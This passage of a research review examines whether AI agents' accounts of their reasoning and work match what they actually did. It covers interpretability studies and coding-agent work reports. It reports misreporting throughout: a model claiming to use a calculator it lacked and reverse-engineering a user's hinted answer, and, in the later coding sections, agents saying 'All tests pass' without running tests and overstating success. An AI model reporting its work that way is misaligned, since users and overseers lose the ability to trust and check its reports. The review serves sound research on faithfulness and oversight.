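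To help separate these possibilities, a tester could change 0.42 to 0.10 in the agent's text, let it continue, and see whether it folds. Changing the decision line from "call" to "fold" would test the last step in the same way. Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning behind multiple-choice answers, and other researchers have made them to driving models' reasoning, but Wang did not try them on the poker agent.

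Kingston and colleagues instead had the agent give its move and its reasons in separate replies. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. At each decision, the model first chose a move. Then, in a request that did not include the move, it gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. A program worked out which moves were best if those probabilities were right.

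Without any memory of earlier hands, the models chose one of these moves 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. A model that always makes the same move will sometimes be right by accident, so Kingston and colleagues also separately analyzed the match-ups in which the model's move usually responded to the state of the game. In those match-ups, Qwen was 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral was 17 points above, and OLMo was 4 points below.

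This is far from the near-perfect agreement between decision and move in Wang's study, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because repeating a decision is much easier than finding the best move for a set of probabilities. The two requests also described the opponent differently, which might explain some of the mismatch. Still, if an agent's beliefs and moves match poorly when it gives them separately, a close match within one reply may arise partly because the model's earlier lines are part of its input when it chooses the move.

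### Checking the reasoning before acting

Developers could also make an agent check its reasoning before it commits to an action. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, built a system called SAVER for this purpose. They call a step of reasoning faithful if the evidence and the earlier steps support it, which is closer to checking a report against a log than to finding the cause of a decision. The system works as follows:

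1. The model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles, for example one that starts from assumptions and one that starts from evidence.
2. The system picks two that differ in structure.
3. An auditor, which relies on the same language model, looks for six kinds of fault, including contradictions, circular arguments and unjustified inferences. For each fault it states what a correction would have to achieve.
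4. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the auditor checks again, for up to ten rounds.
5. The system commits to the better of the two repaired versions.

In one example, the agent has to find the seating capacity of an arena. It guesses a range of 3,500 to 4,000 in one line of reasoning and settles on 3,700. The auditor flags the guess, and the repaired version uses the exact number from a source.

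Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on six sets of questions with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, where each question requires information from several sources. "Debate" is an existing method in which several copies of a model argue before answering.

| Method | Answers exactly right | Faults per line of reasoning | Reasoning without faults |
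|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 38.3% | 1.98 | 24.9% |
| Debate | 43.1% | 1.33 | 36.7% |
| SAVER without auditing | 43.8% | 1.37 | 42.7% |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0% | 1.56 | 33.7% |
| Full SAVER | 43.7% | 0.37 | 81.4% |

The drop in faults is large, but Yuan and colleagues counted them with the same auditing procedure that SAVER uses to decide when to stop. Since SAVER rewrites its text until that procedure detects no faults, it will naturally score well on this measure. Independent human judges would provide a better test.

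More surprisingly, full SAVER is about five percentage points more accurate than ordinary chain of thought, but no more accurate than the versions without auditing or repair. The gain therefore seems to come from other parts of the system, such as writing several lines of reasoning and choosing between them. Correcting faulty steps made the text more orderly but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because many answers had never depended on those steps.

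The tests also involved answering questions, so they don't show how SAVER would affect an agent that has to act. In poker, an auditor wouldn't need a language model to catch the hand with 42% equity, because a few lines of code could compare 0.42 with 0.217 and send the decision back. The agent could then pass the audit by raising, or by changing its equity estimate to 0.20 and calling as before.

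## Comparing a language model's self-account with its internal computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When Anthropic researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model had used a different method.

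To compare a language model's self-account with its internal computation, researchers have to look at the model's activations. A language model passes each token of text through a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers, the activations, for that token. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, each list has 2,880 numbers. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program that predicts a fact from these numbers, such as whether an agent is carrying a key. A successful probe shows that the information is there, though the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers run an intervention test in which they edit the activations instead of the words.

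### How the model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on the sum along two main pathways at once:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the model uses | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
| What it concludes | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model combines the two results to get 95. Its account was partly right, because it had used the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, but neither pathway carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer within the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same pathways.

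The researchers started by training a more readable copy of the model. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the copy replaces the neurons with 30 million *features*, each of which is active only occasionally and often has a recognisable meaning. To see what the arithmetic features responded to, they ran prompts for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then calculated which features influenced which others for 36 + 59, and removed the features that contributed little. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by editing that model's activations.

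In one test, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

That result confirms that the feature affects the last digit, but it would also fit the school method. Suppressing the last-digit features in 36 + 59 is a better test of the model's account. When the team did this, the rough estimate of the sum stayed mostly intact. If the model had used the school method, the estimate should have been disrupted, because the tens depend on the carry from the ones.

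Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. It also doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. A method this incomplete is better at finding a pathway than at ruling one out, so the model might still carry a 1 in a pathway the researchers couldn't see, though the editing results make this less likely.

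They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learning to do sums through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Nothing made its explanations match its method. The Frogger agent had the same problem, although a separate network wrote its explanations.

The researchers used the same method to check written reasoning. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as its text indicated. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer, five times the cosine, was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8. Behavioural tests can show that a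 hint changed an answer, but this method also let the researchers see how. However, they already suspected what they would find, so these cases don't show how well the method would work on an explanation nobody had reason to doubt.

### What a grid-world agent believes and what it does

An agent's decision usually depends on what it believes about its surroundings. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this with gpt-oss-20b in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The agent has to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it receives the whole grid and is told whether it has the key, then reasons and moves one square. They recorded 3,194 decisions and could calculate the best move for each.

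They measured the agent's beliefs by asking it questions, such as whether the square to its left was a wall, and by training probes on its activations. The table shows how accurate the probes were in situations they weren't trained on.

| Fact | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
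| Position to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

A random guess at the agent's exact position would be right 2.6% of the time, so the activations contain a good deal of information about where the agent is. That information becomes harder to read after the agent has reasoned.

The agent's own answers were more accurate than the probes. In 15 situations where the researchers had both its answers and probe results, the agent was right about every neighbouring wall, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction and the moment. Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the answers are a more faithful record of the agent's beliefs. To answer a question, the model processes the grid again, and it may pick up information that played no part in the original decision.

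In three of its mistakes, the agent moved towards a wall even though, when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These are only three cases, chosen because the agent had failed, but they show that an agent can give a true answer about a wall and still not act on it.

The researchers also calculated how well each move fitted the beliefs read from the activations. Their measure, the *belief-action gap*, is

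R = max E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

where a is the agent's move, a′ ranges over all four moves, and g(s, a) is how much the agent values the square it would reach from situation s. E averages over the situations the agent might be in, according to the probes. A gap of zero means that no other move would have been better given those beliefs.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning brings the agent's moves into line with its beliefs, even though the beliefs become less precise. But they had to estimate the agent's values from its moves, and those estimates predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after. Some of the drop in the gap may therefore come from better estimates of the agent's values.

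### When the agent makes up its mind

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify the sentence where the agent announced its choice. The preference had settled before that sentence in about 99.9% of these cases, typically 523 tokens earlier.

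The agent's stated beliefs also did little to explain its changes of mind. It changed its preferred move 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did any of its answers about neighbouring walls, the key and the door go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. Its answers would therefore rarely support an explanation such as "I turned back because I had misread the wall." However, the questions covered only the immediate surroundings, and the agent may have changed its view of the route further ahead.

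### Transplanted reasoning and edited activations

The researchers next took the agent's reasoning from one decision and paired it with the grid from another, where the agent had made a different move. They did this 396 times, using the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning, and made the agent choose immediately. The agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally made with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid.

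The researchers could also redirect the agent by adding a single sentence claiming that its second choice was the correct move. The agent always switched if it had given its original move a probability below 70%, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

This is good evidence that the text affects the move, and the effect is much clearer than in the driving models. But the added sentence names a move without giving a reason, so the test doesn't show whether the agent responds to reasons. The agent also had no chance to look at the grid again and reject the suggestion. The transplants are more informative on this point, because the early part of the reasoning mostly describes the grid. The agent may have accepted a description of the wrong situation and chosen a sensible move for it.

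Editing activations gave the researchers much less control. They edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decided the agent was. The probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.77, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning.

| Edit | Agent switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a pattern associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
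| Add a random pattern of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activations with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all the activations for the 12 tokens | 20.8% |

The targeted pattern did no better than a random one. Okcu and colleagues take this to show that researchers can read information from a model without being able to use it to control the model. They add that the information may still affect the agent's decisions, since they tried only certain edits in certain layers and had no edit known to work on this model to compare them with.

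The weak effect has two other likely causes. The probe had predicted how decided the agent was, not which option it would choose, so this may have been the wrong place to intervene to change the choice. The edits also left the rest of the reasoning in place, typically well over a thousand tokens, and the model could still draw on it when choosing.

Edits have worked better on another agent. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that operates live websites by choosing from a list of possible actions. Almost a third of its actions were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

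A probe could predict such mistakes before the agent wrote anything. Given one invalid action and one valid one, it scored the invalid one as more likely to be a mistake 80% of the time. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid.

That is far more control than in the grid world, but Aghzal and colleagues consider it only a partial explanation. The edit lost much of its effect when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently, and they could not trace the mistakes to any small set of components. An engineer could use the edit to fix the agent without knowing why it had looked for a search box.

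### Planting a thought and asking about it

The addition example shows that a model can describe its own computation wrongly, but not that it always does. To test whether a model's description is accurate, researchers need to know what is in its activations, and the simplest way is to put a known concept there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls this *concept injection*.

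To get a pattern for the word "ocean", for example, he records the model's activations when he asks it to tell him about the word, and subtracts the average activations for other words. He then tells the model that he may inject a thought, adds the pattern to its activations, and asks whether it detects anything.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four conditions:

1. It is accurate.
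2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
3. That dependence is internal, so the model didn't work out its state by reading its own output.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in this state, and isn't just putting an impulse into words.

He has no direct test for the last condition, so he tries to test it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an injected thought. A model that is merely more likely to talk about the sea might say "ocean" when asked what it is thinking about, but to answer "yes" to his question, it also has to detect that something is unusual.

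Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. When the concept was injected at the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Another model graded the answers and accepted only those that reported the injection before mentioning the concept.

Lindsey checked whether the injected patterns only made the model more inclined to say "yes" by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. He also checked whether the model was claiming an injection as an excuse to talk about the word, by inviting it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections.

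The failures are often easy to recognise. After one injection, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial, it began to describe its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection. Anyone reading its output could have concluded the same, so its report does not meet the third condition.

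The model did much worse without any warning about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept. He thinks that even in the successful trials, the model may have made up further details, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an agent explaining its actions. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer, then asked the model about it. The model normally said that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional, which was false because he had chosen it. What the model said about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the conversation.

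### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large models with publicly available weights. These models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly.

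This suggests that these models detect an anomaly and then guess its content. Lindsey's results only partly fit that description. Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", which are unlikely default guesses. But when he injected random patterns, it sometimes noticed them and named words with no discernible connection to one another. A variant of Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests also sometimes reported injections that had not happened, and "apple" was one of its two most common answers.

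A model's ability to detect injections seems to depend heavily on its training. Lindsey found that models without the later training that turns them into assistants could not tell whether an injection had occurred. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant it was trained to be. They report moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts.

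### Training a model to explain itself

If ordinary training doesn't make a model's explanations match its computation, developers could train it directly to give explanations that do. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts. In one trial it correctly identified "volcano", a concept that had not appeared in its training. This result is encouraging, but naming an injected concept is much simpler than explaining a decision.

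In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what information their features encode, how their internal activations affect one another, and which parts of the input influenced the output. The researchers took the correct answers from existing methods for analysing networks. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models also had some success with questions not in their training data.

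The third task is the most useful for an agent's account. If a driving model could reliably report that the pedestrian had influenced its braking and the parked bicycle had not, a passenger would get the answer that researchers now have to find by editing the scene. But the training is limited by the methods that supply the correct answers, so a model trained on the incomplete pathways for 36 + 59 would learn to leave out whatever the researchers had missed.

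Li and colleagues also trained models to explain a different model's computations. A model generally explained its own computations better than another model did, even when the other model was much more capable.

### Privileged access or an outsider's guess?

A model has *privileged access* to its own states if it can learn about them in a way that an outside observer cannot. Without such access, it would have to infer them from the conversation and general knowledge, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. A good outside observer can often describe a model's states correctly, so accurate self-reports alone do not show that the model has privileged access.

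The model's account of its addition looks like an outsider's guess, because anyone who learned addition at school could have written it. The grid-world agent's correct answers about walls aren't evidence that it has access to its own computation either. They describe its surroundings rather than how it reached its decision, and another model could have read them off the same grid.

The injection experiments offer stronger evidence. If a model reports an unusual thought before any trace of it appears in the text, an observer with only the transcript could not have known about it. Lindsey's controls make it unlikely that a general tendency to say "yes" explains these reports. Still, the models' access to their internal states seems inconsistent, and the models that Lederman and Mahowald tested could often detect only that something was odd. Lindsey cautions that the mechanism could be shallow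 and specialised, and that models would never encounter injection in normal use.

Li and colleagues tested most directly whether a model has privileged access to its own computation or can only study itself from outside. They gave the same training to a model explaining itself and to another model explaining the first. The model explaining itself did better, which is hard to explain if it can only study itself from outside. However, they attribute the success of their training only partly to privileged access. An advantage that appears after special training also doesn't mean that an ordinary model draws on its internal states when a user asks why it did something.

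None of these experiments asked an agent why it made a move and checked the answer against its activations. The grid world would be a good place to try this. When Okcu and colleagues replaced all the activations for the last 12 tokens, about a fifth of the agent's moves changed to the one the researchers intended, although the text stayed the same. They could ask the agent why it made such a move, then ask a second model that had seen only the grid and the reasoning. If both gave the same reason, such as a clear path to the key, the agent would probably be explaining its move as an outsider would.

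## Coding agents' reports on their own work

Finding out whether an agent's stated reason for a move was the real one requires access to its internal computation. A claim such as a coding agent's statement that it ran the tests is easier to check, because the agent's execution log should contain a command that ran them. In two 2026 studies, researchers checked claims this way in real programming sessions. They examined the agent's *work report*, the message telling the user what it did and achieved.

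A session can leave three records: a plan, a log of tool calls and a final report. The agent writes the plan in prose, such as "I'll read the settings file and then fix the date format", or as a task list, and often adds to it after seeing more of the code. It then makes tool calls, which are requests to read a file, edit one or run a command, and the surrounding software carries them out and logs them. When the agent stops, it writes the report. The same language model writes the plan and the report, and nothing in this arrangement prevents it from claiming more in the report than the log supports.

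Many users read little besides the agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a median of 59 tool calls per session in their data, and they cite earlier research in which developers relied on summaries and spot checks because full logs were tedious to verify. A second agent that resumes the work may also depend on the first agent's report.

### SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions

Both studies use SWE-chat, a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (*SWE-chat*, 2026) collect from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Participating developers install a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting code changes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's 5,851 sessions come from an early release, which covered 205 projects. By September 2026, the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects.

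In 41% of the sessions in the larger release, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the user kept. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the most common agent in the dataset, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was similar when the agent had written nearly all the code.

The sessions come from early adopters who work on public projects and agreed to publish their logs, and these developers may not represent programmers in companies. About 16% of the sessions in the September release come from the recording tool maker's own project. If a developer throws away all of the agent's work, the session never reaches the dataset, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing.

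### Three measures and a toy session

To compare the three records, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, tool call and claim into one of six types, such as reading, writing and executing. Running a test counts as executing, but it is labeled "test" in the example below for clarity.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plan (P) | read, write, test |
| Log (L) | read, read, write |
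| Report (R) | read, write, test |

This agent planned to run a test, didn't run it, and reported that it had. Two of the measures use the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of items that occurs in two lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. The LCS of the plan and the log is "read, write", which has a length of 2.

**Divergence** is how far the agent departed from its plan:

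Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P| = 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33

Here |P| is the number of planned steps. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none of them.

**Omission** is the share of the log that the report leaves out:

Om = 1 − (log entries that a claim refers to) / |L| = 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33

The report's "read" matches one of the two reads and its "write" matches the write, which leaves one read unmentioned.

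**Repair** is positive if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R| = 3/3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33

The name refers to the idea that the report patches over the agent's departure from its plan.

If the agent had left the test out of its report, repair would have fallen to zero. Omission would still have been 0.33, because it counts only log entries that the report doesn't mention and isn't affected by false claims about things that never happened.

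The researchers also measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave a language model only the report, had it list the types of action the report implied, and compared the list with the log. They scored the match using F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were in the log with the share of logged actions that were on the list. If the model listed "read, write, test" for the toy report, both shares would be two thirds and the score would be 0.67.

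### Nine per cent of the actions

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, the average omission score was 0.906. The reports therefore left out all but about 9% of actions on average, which is the one in eleven given in the introduction. The reconstruction score, the share of the log recovered, averaged 0.20, or one fifth, with a median of 0.14.

These numbers mostly measure how short the reports are. The median report contained four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one log entry, so the claim "I read all twelve configuration files" gets credit for only one file. In a session with 59 tool calls, a report with four claims can be matched to at most 7% of the calls even if every claim is accurate. Its omission score therefore can't be lower than 0.93, and the median score was 0.949.

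The reconstruction score has a similar ceiling. A perfectly accurate list of four actions, compared with a log of 59, would score

2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13

which is close to the median the researchers found. They made the same calculation when they rejected an alternative formula for repair, but they did not apply it to the reconstruction score.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a useful summary has to omit things, and their finding is how much the reports shorten the record. But users mainly care whether a report omits something that would change their decision, such as a failed test or a deleted folder. The logs contain 1,148 commands that are hard to undo, including forced pushes and recursive deletions. The paper does not give the number of these that the reports mentioned, which would be much more informative than an average over all actions.

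In the study's one comparison with later events, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer afterwards changed or removed code the agent had written. The difference is statistically significant but too small for a user to judge the quality of the work by the brevity of the report.

### Reports that lean towards the plan

Only 2,646 sessions contained both a log and a plan that the researchers could extract. In these sessions, the agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and divergence averaged 0.36. Divergence did not predict whether the developer would later change the agent's code.

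Repair could be calculated for 2,327 sessions. Its median was zero, and it was positive in 39% of them, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. However, repair rose with divergence, by an average of about 0.39 for an increase of 0.5. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that an agent's report follows its actions when the agent keeps to the plan, and shifts back towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

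Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the whole plan occurs in the log in the right order. Any sequence that the report shares with the plan must then also occur in the log, so repair cannot be positive. The researchers describe the negative median in this group as a sign that reports track the log, but a positive median was impossible. When they controlled for the lengths of the three records, 95% of the trend remained, but this doesn't remove the constraint.

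The way the researchers sorted actions into types may also contribute. They sorted tool calls by tool and command, but plans and reports by their wording. An agent that searches a file with a shell command might write "search the file" in its plan and "searched the file" in its report. Both would count as reading, while the log entry would count as executing. The report would then match the plan better than the log, even though it was accurate. One way to estimate both effects would be to pair each plan and log with a report from a different session and measure how much of the trend remained.

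The toy session shows that the drift can happen, and it is a natural mistake for a system that writes its report with the plan still in its input. We can be less certain about how often it happens than the strong correlation suggests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also caution that their result doesn't show intent or establish that the reports are wrong about outcomes.

### A rate of unsupported claims that its authors set aside

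The study's program judged 35.3% of the reports' claims to be unsupported by the log, though the study doesn't lead with this figure. The program reached 45% of its verdicts with simple rules, such as checking whether a named file appeared in the log, and most of the others with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, and the researchers accepted 36. They agreed with the model on only 55 cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

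Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. They keep the omission figure, although it also relies partly on the model, because a lenient judge can only make reports appear to cover more of the log than they do.

In one example the researchers checked by hand, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files but never running a test. In another, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. The researchers think the agents may well have believed these claims.

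### Are inaccurate reports becoming more common?

A larger analysis, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from another tool that saves developers' conversations with agents. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

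Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6% of the episodes, less often than violations of the developer's instructions (38.3%) and misread intentions (27.0%). In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer tried it and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

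Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of such episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. Yang, He and colleagues, who carried out the second main study, refer to this rise when they call unfaithful reporting a growing concern. But the share can rise even if the number of inaccurate reports falls. For example, if the number of episodes fell from 100 to 60 and the number with inaccurate reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%.

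The mix of sessions also changed, with command-line sessions concentrated towards the end of the period. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line tools and 20.4% in code editors, so the growing number of command-line sessions would raise the overall share of inaccurate reports even if neither kind of tool had changed. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The data therefore only weakly support the claim that other problems became less common faster than inaccurate reports did.

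### What 339 disputed claims got wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang and colleagues examined what was wrong with such reports. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. They compared each claim with the log and could classify 339.

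| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to expect every result. The page still requested 100. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound, but nothing it had observed singled out that component. |
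| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy. The health check had been on an older version. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Overstated success takes several forms. In 110 claims, the agent presented work as complete although a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that its code did not provide under some condition. In another 56, it treated a step it had actually completed as proof of a further result. For example, an agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

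The percentages cover only mistakes that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they probably overrepresent cases where agents overstated their success. A user who tries a broken feature will quickly notice the problem, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong cause for a bug it fixed.

Yang and colleagues checked the agents' admissions by looking for the discrepancy in the log, and they left 56 further claims unclassified because the records were not enough to settle them. This was sensible because a model's admission is also a self-report and can be wrong. In Lindsey's concept-injection experiments, for example, a model accepted a word as intentional even though Lindsey had inserted it.

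### A push to the wrong branch

In one case, an agent's report was wrong even though the agent had done nearly everything it claimed. The agent had to resolve conflicts between newer code and a contributor's *pull request*, a request for the project's owners to accept the changes on a particular *branch*, or line of development. The branch was in the contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project.

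The agent merged the two sets of changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request still tracked the branch in the fork.

| Part of the work | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| Merge the changes | Yes |
| Pass the tests | Yes |
| Push a branch | Yes |
| Update the pull request | No |

A checker that looked in the log for a push would find one and miss the mistake. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measures would not detect it either, because a push to the fork and a push to the main project are the same type of action. Someone can find the mistake only by comparing the destination of the push with the branch that the pull request tracks.

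The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the agent's report. The agent first tried pushing to a branch with the expected name, which changed nothing. It eventually found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project, pushed to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request now contained the merge.

Yang and colleagues measured this kind of follow-up in 286 cases:

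| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Further messages from the user | 4.3 | 3 |
| Tool calls | 35 | 19 |
| Recorded response and execution time | 12.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. After the first complaint, the rate was still 31%.

The reports don't account for all of this. In the pull-request case, the agent spent most of its effort finishing the job, which it would have had to do after an honest report too. Users may also have been annoyed that the software was broken, whatever the agent had told them. To isolate the effect of a false report, researchers would need to compare these cases with similar unfinished work that the agent had reported accurately. Still, correcting the record usually took more than one reply in these cases.

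### One or more unfaithful claims in 162 of 435 reports

Yang and colleagues couldn't tell from disputed claims how common the problem was, so they also drew a random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions. They took one work report from each session where they could, for a total of 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the labels.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Users had not necessarily objected to these claims, so the sample includes mistakes that Tang and colleagues' method would miss.

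The 37% is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim, so it can include reports that are otherwise accurate. Longer reports have more chances to contain such a claim. The label also covers claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. However, the researchers did not count claims they could not resolve, or any they failed to extract, as unfaithful. They present the figure as describing only these 435 reports, not the whole dataset.

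In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce's Docent team (2026) reported severe "overselling" in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, a much lower figure than Yang and colleagues' 37%. The team used Claude Opus 5 to look for overselling, meaning messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better verified than it was. A case was severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use. An agent that reported 14 files instead of ten would count towards the 37% but almost certainly not towards the 1.8%. The two results are compatible if small overstatements are common and serious ones are rare.

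### Omission, error, unsupported certainty and deceit

Reports can mislead in four ways that call for different evidence. All of them can arise from a single test run:

| | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A test failed, and the report doesn't mention it | The failure is in the log and missing from the report |
| Error | The agent reports that all the tests passed, but one failed | The log contradicts the claim |
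| Unsupported certainty | The agent reports that the code passes the tests, but never ran them | The log contains nothing that supports the claim, which may still be true |
| Deceit | The agent has concluded that a test failed, and reports a pass to mislead the user | Evidence of what the agent had concluded and why it wrote something else |

A log is good evidence of an agent's omissions and errors, provided it is complete. If it is incomplete, the agent may have taken actions that were not recorded. When Tang and colleagues examined the episodes that their second pass had rejected, the most common fault, at 36%, was an accusation that the agent had not done something it might have done outside the recorded conversation.

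Identifying unsupported certainty takes more judgement because someone has to decide how much evidence a claim needs. Yang and colleagues accepted a claim that a standard installation command had created a file, since the file wasn't there before and the command normally creates it. A stricter reader would want to see the file. The 37% includes both errors and unsupported certainty, and the paper doesn't report them separately for the random sample.

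Logs can seldom establish that an agent's report was deceitful. Deceit depends on what the agent had concluded when it wrote the report, and its reasoning text is the only direct trace of that in this data. In the early release of SWE-chat, only 11.5% of sessions contain any reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters. Longer text would still be imperfect evidence, since a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

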